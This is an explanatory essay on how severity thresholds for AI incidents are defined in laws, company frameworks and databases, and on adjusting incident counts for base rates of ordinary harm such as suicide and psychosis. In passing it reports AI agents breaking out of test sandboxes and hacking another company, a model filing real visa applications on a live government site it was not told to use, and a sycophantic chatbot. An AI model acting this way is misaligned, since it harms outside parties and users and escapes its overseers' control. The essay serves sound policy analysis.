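# Setting severity thresholds for AI incidents against the base rates of ordinary harm

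## Why AI incidents need a severity threshold, and how one can go wrong

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or, on some definitions, comes close to causing it. Incidents range from trivial mistakes to deaths. A *severity threshold* is the level of harm or danger at which an event gets a label such as "serious", "critical" or "catastrophic". The label brings duties, such as a company having to tell a regulator or an investigator having to open a file. Lawmakers, AI companies and the editors of incident databases have written such thresholds, but they disagree about where to set them and what they should measure.

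A threshold can go wrong by excluding incidents it should cover, as events in 2026 showed. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer on their own, broke out of the environments where developers were testing them and got into other organisations' systems. In one case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but the state said that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53. After the hack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) concluded in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout so far had clearly met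 the threshold in California's law, or in the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in 2027 with essentially the same definition.

A large user base creates the opposite problem. OpenAI had more than 1 billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Among a billion people, some will kill themselves, crash a car or lose their savings to fraud in any week, and many of them will have used a chatbot shortly before. If a misfortune strikes one person in a million each week and users are like everyone else, about 1,000 users will suffer it every week even if the chatbot has no effect. A threshold triggered by 50 such cases would be triggered every week, so a regulator would learn nothing from it.

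### The basic terms

*Severity* is how much harm an event does, or could have done, regardless of how likely it was. A broken hip from a fall on the stairs is more severe than a bruised shin. *Likelihood* is how probable an event is over a given period or amount of use. The same stairs might cause a bruised shin every year and a broken hip every thirty years. *Risk* combines the two, in the simplest version by multiplying probability by harm. A handrail lowers the risk of the stairs by making falls less likely, without making any particular fall hurt less.

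Multiplying probability by severity can give the same result for very different risks. One certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death, but it is far from obvious that a regulator should treat them alike.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many later ones build on, defines an *incident* as an event that leads to actual harm, such as a tenant falling on the stairs. A *hazard*, such as a loose stair tread, is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A *near miss* is an event that caused little or no harm but could plausibly have caused much, as when the tenant trips on the loose tread and catches the rail. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) also grades incidents by severity,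 from incident to serious incident to disaster, and distinguishes serious hazards from less severe ones.

Others define these terms differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and notes that as of July 2025 there was no consensus definition. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the main definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that the public AI Incident Database includes "near harm", while the EU's AI Act rests mainly on harm that has happened. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have since defined a "control incident", in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone outside is affected. So a breakout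 that hurts nobody can be a full incident under the US guidance and a near miss under the 2025 paper. It may not be reportable in the EU at all. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably leaves out the Hugging Face hack, although non-binding guidance from the European Commission does include cybersecurity breaches.

A *base rate* is how often a given harm occurs in a given population whether or not the suspected cause, such as AI, is present. People fall even on sound stairs, say once in every 100,000 climbs. *Exposure* is the amount of use over which the harm is counted, here perhaps the 50,000 climbs the tenants make in a year. Multiplying the base rate by the exposure gives the *expected count*, which is half a fall a year in this building. If two tenants fall this year, the *excess harm* is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 falls, which may be due to the loose tread or to bad luck.

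The main reporting laws require a causal link between the AI system and the harm, which excludes coincidences case by case without using expected counts. That works when the chain of events is visible. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ran ten AI incidents through an eight-step procedure for deciding which ones warrant an international response. For psychological harm from chatbots, they found that nobody could tell for a single interaction whether the harm would have occurred without the AI. They could rate the harm as severe only after pooling the cases. But the number of pooled cases means little without a base rate, an estimate of how many would have occurred anyway.

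A threshold can go wrong in two ways. In a *false alarm*, an ordinary event crosses the threshold, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke detector. In a *miss*, a dangerous event fails to cross it, as when a sofa smoulders all night without setting off the detector. Making the detector more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms, and making it less sensitive does the reverse. Reducing both requires measuring something that tracks the danger better.

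### Four uses for one line

Whether SB 53 missed the breakouts of 2026 depends on the law's purpose. A defender could reasonably say it didn't, because the legislature set most of the law's thresholds at death and injury, and the breakouts killed and injured nobody. But Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. They also list models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases among the risks that are no longer hypothetical. If the aim is evidence, the law missed those events by leaving their disclosure voluntary.

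People want a severity threshold for more than evidence. It may also determine whether a company must report an incident to a regulator, whether anyone investigates, whether the developer pauses a deployment, and whether the public hears about the incident.

A report is the least burdensome of these. It moves information from the company that holds it to an office that can compare it with other reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists several uses for this information, among them preventing repeats, spotting new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that one strange event is easy to dismiss as an edge case, while a collection of them shows which failures recur. A regulator needs many reports for all of this, including reports of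 events that hurt nobody, so the threshold for reporting should be low.

Investigations take scarce expert time, and the size of the harm is a poor guide to which incidents to investigate. The hundredth case of a known failure may be worse for its victims than the first case of an unknown one, but teach investigators much less. Novelty therefore deserves more weight in deciding what to investigate than it would in a count of injuries.

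Pausing a deployment helps only if it comes before most of the harm, so a threshold based on a death toll would almost always trigger the pause too late. A pause also takes a working product away from everyone who was using it safely, which is a reason to require stronger evidence for a pause than for a report. The case for telling the public depends largely on whether people can act on the news. They can change their passwords after a data leak, for example, but can do little about a contained failure in a laboratory.

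A little decision theory makes the conflict between these uses more exact. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability *p* that an event points to a real danger. Acting on a harmless event costs *F*, and failing to act on a dangerous one costs *M*. Acting is the better bet when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

As a hypothetical example, if a needless report does 1 unit of harm and a missed one does 99, the company should report any event with more than a 1% chance of real danger. If a needless pause does 100 units of harm and a missed one does 300, the developer should pause only if that chance is above 25%. An event with a 10% chance of being dangerous would then justify a report but not a pause, so the two decisions need different thresholds.

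Reports impose a burden, though, and *F* is never zero. Sidhu and colleagues point out that high volumes of alerts force human operators to triage constantly, and that the balance between sensitivity and workload may get harder to keep as systems grow. Hoefer raises a different problem, which is that a candid report lays out what failed and when the company knew, and this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to a safety engineer.

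One of Hoefer's cases shows that the four uses can lead to different decisions. An Anthropic model was being tested on filling out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The event would rate close to zero on any scale of harm done, and an urgent public warning would have achieved little. But the model had crossed from a test into a live government process without being told to. That is a good reason to report the event, as Anthropic did, and to investigate it, and a fair reason to stop that kind of test until someone understands what happened.

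The ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include separate entries for shutting down undesired activity, verifying containment before agents resume work, notifying government and sharing information publicly. The agencies also advise developers to set up severity scoring for control incidents and near misses, but they list severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now each developer has to devise its own scale.

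Others have proposed more than one threshold. Gomez and colleagues would escalate events that need international coordination, issue alerts for those that call only for shared information or support, and discard the rest. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, an advocate of federal incident reporting suggests mandatory reports for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, with a voluntary channel for near misses and operational failures. The EU's AI Act has one definition of "serious incident" but several reporting deadlines, which Sidhu and colleagues give as 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise.

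A single number still has advantages. Everyone can remember it, and a company has fewer boundaries to argue over. But whoever picks the number has to decide which of the four uses it will fit poorly.

### Who sets thresholds, and when they apply

Legislatures write thresholds into statutes, and those for reporting duties mostly apply after an event, as in California and the EU. Developers set thresholds in *frontier safety frameworks*, published policies on which model capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards, and apply them before any harm has occurred. As of July 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic had committed to notifying the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the second of its safety levels, and Google DeepMind had a commitment linked to its "Critical Capability Levels".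 Database editors apply thresholds after somebody has written up the event. For MIT's AI Incident Tracker, for example, a language model reads the reports on each case in the AI Incident Database and rates the harm on a five-level scale from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic", separately for each of 13 types of harm, as MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* explains.

A risk threshold therefore applies to a possible outcome, while an incident threshold applies to a real event. A developer setting a risk threshold has to estimate from tests how bad an outcome could be and how likely it is, then compare the result with the level of risk it is prepared to accept. An incident investigator has logs, dates and perhaps injuries, and has to establish how much harm occurred and whether the AI system caused it. Base rates matter to both. The developer can use the background risk of a disaster as an *anchor*, meaning an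 outside fact used to set the acceptable level of risk, and the investigator can subtract the expected number of cases from the number observed.

Using the same threshold for planning and for reporting can cause problems. SB 53 counts harm as catastrophic when more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or when property damage exceeds $1 billion. This is defensible for planning, since it identifies the disasters developers should prepare for. But the law also applies it to one of the four kinds of incident that developers must report, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and it is very high for that purpose. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, yet falls below both figures. Two other kinds, theft of a model's weights and loss of control, count only if they cause death or injury. The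 fourth does not require injury, but it covers only a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that leaves its sandbox and enters another company's servers, without injuring anyone or clearly deceiving its developer, fits none of the four.

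## What "severe" and "catastrophic" mean in current laws, company frameworks and databases

SB 53's list of reportable incidents rests on a definition of "catastrophic risk" that New York and Illinois have since copied. In the enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

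- gives expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 51 serious injuries and no deaths would meet its casualty threshold. Summaries tend to omit the injuries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives California's figure as "50+ deaths", and the overview in *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, gives it as "more than 50 deaths". Comparing SB 53 with a disaster database that counts only deaths will make the legal threshold seem higher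 than it is.

The list of conduct narrows the definition at least as much as the figures do. Suppose criminals use a frontier model to attack a hospital network, and 60 patients die. If the criminals directed the model at every step, the attack would not count, because the model had human supervision. Or suppose hospital software built on a frontier model gets a drug dose wrong and 60 patients die in one night. That would probably not count either, because a dosing error involves no weapon, crime or escape.

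The act also excludes risks from information that a user could have found in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). This crudely allows for a base rate, because a model's help to a poisoner doesn't make the risk catastrophic if a library book would have helped just as much.

The definition is vaguest about probability. It gives an exact figure for severity but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material", a phrase the act does not define. Two developers could agree that a model might help to kill 1,000 people, but if one put the chance at one in a thousand a year and the other at one in a million, they could reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applies.

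### One injury or fifty-one casualties

The four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report have very different thresholds. For loss of control and for stolen model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), a single death or bodily injury is enough, and the injury need not be serious. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised must, on the natural reading, reach 51 casualties or $1 billion. Deception needs no casualties, but it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the definition of catastrophic risk includes the 50-person figure.

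The theft of a model is reportable if it leads to a minor injury to one person, but not if it has led to no harm so far, although a regulator would want to know in either case.

The same act uses a broader definition in its whistleblower chapter, which begins with California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*. That definition covers all foundation models rather than only frontier models, and it counts a theft of weights that results in property damage of any size. It helps determine which employees have protection when they speak up, but it does not add to what the company must report.

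New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, which set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people or $1 billion. In March 2026 the governor signed a bill that replaced it, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions of both terms almost word for word. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audit checks compliance with the act's existing definitions and does not change the threshold.

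The states differ more on reporting deadlines. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has occurred, so a developer can't extend the deadline by delaying its own conclusion. All three states require disclosure within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

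New York's act avoids one source of false alarms by not counting a fall in the value of equity as damage to property. The California committee reported the same rule in SB 53. Without this exclusion, a company worth $1 trillion would cross the $1 billion threshold whenever bad news about its model lowered its share price by 0.1%.

### The EU and the OECD: a threshold of one

The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold for harm to people. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a single death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act doesn't give a figure for how much property damage counts as serious.

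Causation therefore matters much more under the EU's AI Act than in California. California's threshold of 51 casualties in a single incident already excludes most everyday misfortune, whatever its cause. With a threshold of one death, the AI Act has only the phrase "directly or indirectly leads to" to separate AI harm from coincidence. The draft guidance on the European Commission's *AI Act* page clarifies the definitions and gives practical examples. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, it also covers how to assess whether a system caused an incident.

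That guidance is still a draft, and it applies only to "high-risk" systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as medical devices or hiring. 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the expected start of the reporting duty. Following amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, Latvijas Banka now gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the rules for most high-risk systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that are already regulated.

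Article 55 separately requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) notes in the draft. Companies may sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. The code uses the AI Act's deadlines of 2 days for disruption to critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm, and adds one of 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach (BCLP, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Signatories then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, as the Future of Life Institute summarises.

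The deadlines form a rough severity ranking, and an unusual one, because a cybersecurity breach that injures nobody must be reported sooner than a death. This is probably because a breach can still spread, so a report in the first week may prevent further harm, while a report about a death mostly helps investigators. A theft of model weights would presumably qualify as a serious breach, so a European report could be due within 5 days of a theft that California's law would not cover.

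The Code covers near misses indirectly. A provider reporting a serious incident must include any related patterns from its monitoring, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives individual or aggregate data on near misses as an example. This requirement does not apply to a company that has had near misses but no serious incident.

The Commission says it wants to stay in line with the OECD wherever possible, and the OECD's "serious AI incident" has nearly the same four headings as the EU's. The OECD also has a level that the EU lacks, the "AI disaster", which is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. The definition sets no minimum death toll, and whether an incident qualifies depends on the size of the community as well as the size of the harm. An AI failure that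 put 50 people in intensive care might overwhelm a small island's only hospital but barely strain the hospitals of a large city.

The OECD's approach helps governments decide whether to send outside help in an emergency. But it is a poor basis for a reporting duty, because a model's developer cannot easily judge whether a distant town can cope.

### Company frameworks

When developers put a number on "severe" or "catastrophic" harm, they generally set it much higher than the state laws do. They revise their frameworks often, so each definition here includes its date.

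The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave similar figures as examples of a catastrophe: thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also required that the model directly cause the devastation and that the devastation would not have occurred without the model. This causal test is stricter than SB 53's "materially contribute" and makes excess harm part of the definition.

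Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also uses the term "severe harm" but doesn't put a number on it. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gives no number either, and describes "catastrophic outcomes" as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm to humanity. On a plain reading, Meta's wording sets the highest bar of the four, since an accident that killed 5,000 people would be devastating but would not harm humanity as a whole. But readers can't be sure of that interpretation, and an outsider who thought Meta had misjudged a risk would have no figure to hold the company to.

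In practice, developers apply these harm levels indirectly, by testing for capabilities that could lead to harm on that scale. The California committee's July 2025 analysis, the earlier of its two papers titled *SB 53* (2025), quotes two examples. Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. A model would reach the full threshold if it could cut the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would cross its "high risk" threshold.

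Both thresholds measure how much easier a model makes an attack, not how many casualties result. This implies a comparison with how hard the attack was before, which OpenAI made explicit for biological threats by measuring a model's help against the tools available in 2021. So the companies do use a kind of base rate, but of difficulty rather than harm. Converting a tenfold fall in an attacker's costs into an expected number of deaths would require estimates of how many people want to carry out such an attack and how often they succeed.

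SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework for catastrophic risks as the act defines them. A company that would otherwise reserve the word "catastrophic" for thousands of deaths must still describe how it handles risks to 51 people. But developers may choose their own capability thresholds, and the committee stressed that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for them.

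### How far apart the definitions are

Researchers outside AI have set the threshold far higher. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested that an event killing 10 million people or costing $10 trillion would count as a global catastrophe, while one causing 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not. The table lists their figures beside the AI definitions.

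| Source | Term | Deaths or injuries | Money | Other conditions | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Single incident, frontier model, one of three kinds of conduct | No |
| California, New York, Illinois | Critical safety incident | One death or injury for stolen weights or loss of control; more than 50 for a materialised catastrophic risk; none for deception | More than $1 billion, for a materialised catastrophic risk | Deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, except for deception |
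| EU AI Act | Serious incident | One death or one case of serious harm to health | "Serious" harm to property, no figure | Also covers infrastructure, fundamental rights and the environment | Yes |
| OECD | AI disaster | No figure | No figure | Tests or exceeds a community's capacity to cope | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Applies to capabilities the company tracks | No |
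| Anthropic, September 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | Directly caused by the model and would not have occurred without it | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Severe harm | No figure | No figure | Applies to capabilities the company tracks | No |
| Meta, February 2025 | Catastrophic outcome | No figure | No figure | Large-scale, devastating, potentially irreversible | No |
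| Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008 | Global catastrophe | 10 million would count, 10,000 would not | $10 trillion would count, $10 billion would not | Global in scale | No |

Thresholds for "catastrophic" therefore range from 51 casualties to 10 million deaths, a factor of about 200,000. Part of the gap arises because some definitions concern "global" catastrophes and some count injuries as well as deaths. But even SB 53 and Anthropic's 2023 policy, which apply to the same models, have thresholds that differ by a factor of at least 20 in people harmed and at least 100 in dollars.

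MIT's AI Incident Tracker rates each type of harm separately, so an incident can reach the tracker's top level, "Catastrophic", for a type of harm that involves no deaths. Someone who searched the tracker for catastrophic incidents could easily find some that don't meet SB 53's definition.

The pairs of figures also imply very different exchange rates between people and money. SB 53 equates 50 people killed or seriously injured with $1 billion, or $20 million a person. Bostrom and Ćirković's upper figures come to $1 million a death. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000 and its "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, its definition implies $100 million a person. These ratios would not differ by a factor of 100 if the two figures in each definition had been derived from a shared estimate of the value of a life. The ratios don't need to match, though, and the round numbers were surely meant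 as rough markers.

These differences matter when people use a number from one setting in another. A forecast of a 5% chance of an "AI catastrophe" this decade may be mild if the threshold is 51 casualties but alarming if it is 10 million deaths.

### Where 50 people and $1 billion came from

California's figures changed twice in 15 months. The first version was in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers, including not releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), critical harm meant mass casualties, with no number specified, or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced it with SB 53, a law based mainly on disclosure.

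| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties", no number | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Grouping of events | Related incidents count together, for cyberattacks | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
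| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure | Attacks the model conducts or assists | Attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Stolen weights | Reportable if the theft raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable in every case | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if a model's unrequested behaviour raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable after death, injury or property damage | Reportable only after death or injury |
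| Time to report | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |

The dollar figure doubled between the two bills, and the number of people then fell from 100 to 50 between July and September 2025. The lower number by itself made the law cover more, but almost every other change in those two months narrowed it. The July draft would have required a report of any unauthorised access to model weights, even if nobody was injured, and of any deception a model used to get around its developer's controls, except in a test for such behaviour. By September the committee was describing amendments that restricted some kinds of incident "to those that actually result in harm".

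The wording about money also changed. Damage to "rights in money or property" became damage to, or loss of, property. SB 53's enacted reporting section dropped a trigger that did not depend on harm. Under an amendment Wiener agreed to in July, developers would have had to tell the attorney general the first time a model crossed capability thresholds that the developer had chosen.

Neither of the committee's 2025 analyses explains why the figure should be 100, 50 or $1 billion. The committee came closest in July, when it remarked that such a high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations". That is a reason for a high number, but it would support 30 or 500 just as well. In September the committee reused most of the passage, changed 100 to 50 and left the remark out. Its list of more than ten recent amendments doesn't mention the change.

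The lower figure may have been a concession to the bill's supporters, who were giving up some of what they wanted on audits, penalties and the scope of reporting, though this is only a guess.

Both analyses contain an argument that could have provided a basis for the figures. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on regulating frontier models. They recommended that policymakers focus on "marginal risk", the risk that AI adds to what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The committee presented its definition of catastrophic risk as an answer to that advice, but applied the idea only to the list of conduct, arguing that building a weapon or launching a large cyberattack used to require expert knowledge. It did not ask how often an attack or accident already kills 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property without AI, which would have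 tied the figures to the same principle.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science", in the words of his veto message. The successor bill drew on an expert report, but its harm figures have no stated evidence behind them.

Legislatures often pick round numbers, as they do for speed limits, and a clear, arbitrary line is often better than a well-founded one that nobody can apply. This is a fair defence of having some number, and the exact choice between 50 and 100 may matter little when the other conditions exclude so much. The defence is weaker when other people treat the number as a finding. New York moved from 100 to 50 when its legislature aligned the RAISE Act with California's law, and Illinois followed with the same figure. The three states' apparent agreement about where catastrophe begins therefore comes from one unexplained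 edit by California's legislature.

California has no regular procedure for revisiting that edit. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this review doesn't cover the harm figures. In New York and Illinois, by contrast, agencies must publish annual reports that can recommend changes to any part of the law, starting in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

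## Base rates: harm that would have happened anyway

An expected count takes one line of arithmetic:

expected count = people exposed × base rate × time

Epidemiologists combine people and time into *person-years*. A thousand people who use a product for a year contribute 1,000 person-years, and so do 2,000 people who use it for six months.

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, estimated that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, as Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If users die at the same rate as everyone else, the expected count for a year is

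800,000,000 × 9/100,000 × 1 = 72,000.

So some 72,000 users a year, nearly 200 a day, would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on any of them.

The same calculation applies to psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that usually involves delusions or hallucinations. A large meta-analysis estimated the rate of new psychotic disorders at about 27 per 100,000 person-years (95% confidence interval 22 to 32). The table applies both rates to the October 2025 figure and to the 1.2 billion weekly users reported in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

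| Weekly users | Expected suicides in a year | Expected new psychotic disorders in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million (October 2025) | 72,000 | 216,000 |
| 1.2 billion (September 2026) | 108,000 | 324,000 |

The number of users is uncertain. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in 2025 that their method, which counts logins and browser cookies, can count one person more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. If the 1.2 billion users are really 1 billion people, the expected number of suicides falls from 108,000 to 90,000. Nobody could find a few thousand extra deaths by comparing totals that could be off by 18,000.

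### Whose base rate to use

The *reference class* is the group whose base rate an analyst uses, and the choice of group can matter more than the user count. The worldwide suicide rate includes young children, who rarely die by suicide and rarely use ChatGPT. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. If almost all suicides occur among the other three quarters, the rate in that group is 9 / 0.75 = 12 per 100,000. Using this rate instead of 9 raises the expected count for 1.2 billion users from 108,000 to 144,000, without any new information about chatbots.

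Matching users by age and country would be better still, but the match would need regular updating. According to OpenAI, people over 35 sent a growing share of ChatGPT messages in almost every country over the year to mid-2026, so a base rate matched to users in 2025 will fit users in 2027 less well.

Chatbot use and suicidal thoughts are both common among teenagers. AJMC (2026) cites a 2023 US government survey in which about 1 in 5 high school students had considered attempting suicide, and a 2025 Pew survey in which 28% of those aged 13 to 17 used chatbots daily. If the two were unrelated, about 5.6% of teenagers (0.20 × 0.28) would be daily users who had considered suicide, or about 50 students in a school of 900.

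The choice of base rate is hardest for people who are already ill. Suppose that 500 of 1 million heavy chatbot users die by suicide in a year. At the worldwide rate of 9 per 100,000, the expected count is 90, so the excess is 410. But suppose also that 100,000 of the users had a severe mental illness before they used a chatbot, and that people with that illness die by suicide at a rate of 400 per 100,000. The expected count is then 400 for the ill users plus 81 for the other 900,000, or 481, and the excess falls to 19.

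An analyst can also adjust too much. If chatbots made half of those 100,000 people ill, comparing them with other ill people subtracts some of the harm the analyst is trying to measure. The analyst can avoid this by classifying people by their health before they started using chatbots, but that requires records that AI companies don't have.

### New cases, existing cases and warning signs

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. Tuquero multiplied these percentages by 800 million users and got 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. At 1.2 billion users, the same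 percentages would give 1.8 million and 840,000, though OpenAI has since changed its models and the percentages may have changed too.

Comparing these enormous numbers with suicide deaths can mislead. One would expect about 1,400 suicides a week among 800 million people. The 1.2 million with signs of planning or intent outnumber those deaths by more than 800 to 1, mostly because the great majority of people who think about suicide don't die by it. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would also overstate the yearly total, since many people will show these signs in more than one week.

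Comparisons with the base rate of psychosis need to distinguish *incidence*, the rate of new cases, from *prevalence*, the share of people who have the condition at a given time. At an incidence of 27 per 100,000 a year, 800 million users would have about 4,200 new psychotic disorders a week. OpenAI's figure of 560,000 is about 135 times as many. But about 24 million people, or 0.3% of the world's population, have schizophrenia. At that prevalence, 2.4 million users would already be ill, more than four times OpenAI's figure, before counting anyone with bipolar disorder. People with long-standing illnesses could therefore account for all 560,000. The figure doesn't show whether they do, because it would be the same if 50,000 of those users had been well until they started using the chatbot.

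OpenAI's detection method also produces false positives, as the company explains in a footnote that compares it to a medical test for a rare disease. Suppose 500 in every million users are in a psychotic or manic crisis. A detector that catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of the other users will flag about 900 people, more than half of them by mistake. If the false-positive rate doubles to 1 in 1,000, the reported share rises from 0.09% to 0.14% and would cross a regulator's threshold of 0.1%, even though no more users are in crisis than before.

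### Masley's argument and Alexander's survey

News stories in the spring of 2025 described people who had come to believe that ChatGPT was God or had chosen them for a mission. Masley (2025), in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, replied that such beliefs are unsurprising when a billion people use chatbots every week. He cited published estimates that 25–39% of the 24 million people with schizophrenia and 15–22% of the 40 million with mania or bipolar disorder have religious delusions, which comes to 12 to 18 million people. He applied the upper figure, 1 person in 444 worldwide, to the billion weekly chatbot users and estimated that 2.25 million of them are prone to religious delusions.

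He then assumed that 10,000 people believe a chatbot is God. That is 1 user in 100,000, and a tiny fraction of the people at risk. Reports had surged in April and May, but ChatGPT's user base roughly doubled around then, which should also double the number of delusional users. Masley also pointed out that people interested in mysticism and conspiracy theories could find plenty of encouragement on Google or YouTube.

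The base-rate argument works against treating the raw number of news stories as evidence that chatbots cause harm. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review published in March 2026, found that 71 news articles described only 36 distinct cases. With hundreds of millions of users, one would expect about that many cases to be reported, and far more to occur, whether or not chatbots do any harm.

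It doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. The 2.25 million vulnerable users who could account for 10,000 delusions by coincidence are also people whom a flattering chatbot might make worse. If chatbots caused 1% of them to have an episode they would otherwise have avoided, 22,500 people would be affected, more than twice Masley's 10,000. The surge in reports is also ambiguous. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that its GPT-4o model had become sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users, so user growth and harm from chatbots would both lead to a rise in the same two months. The number of cases per user could help distinguish the two explanations, since user growth alone wouldn't change that rate, but nobody had measured it.

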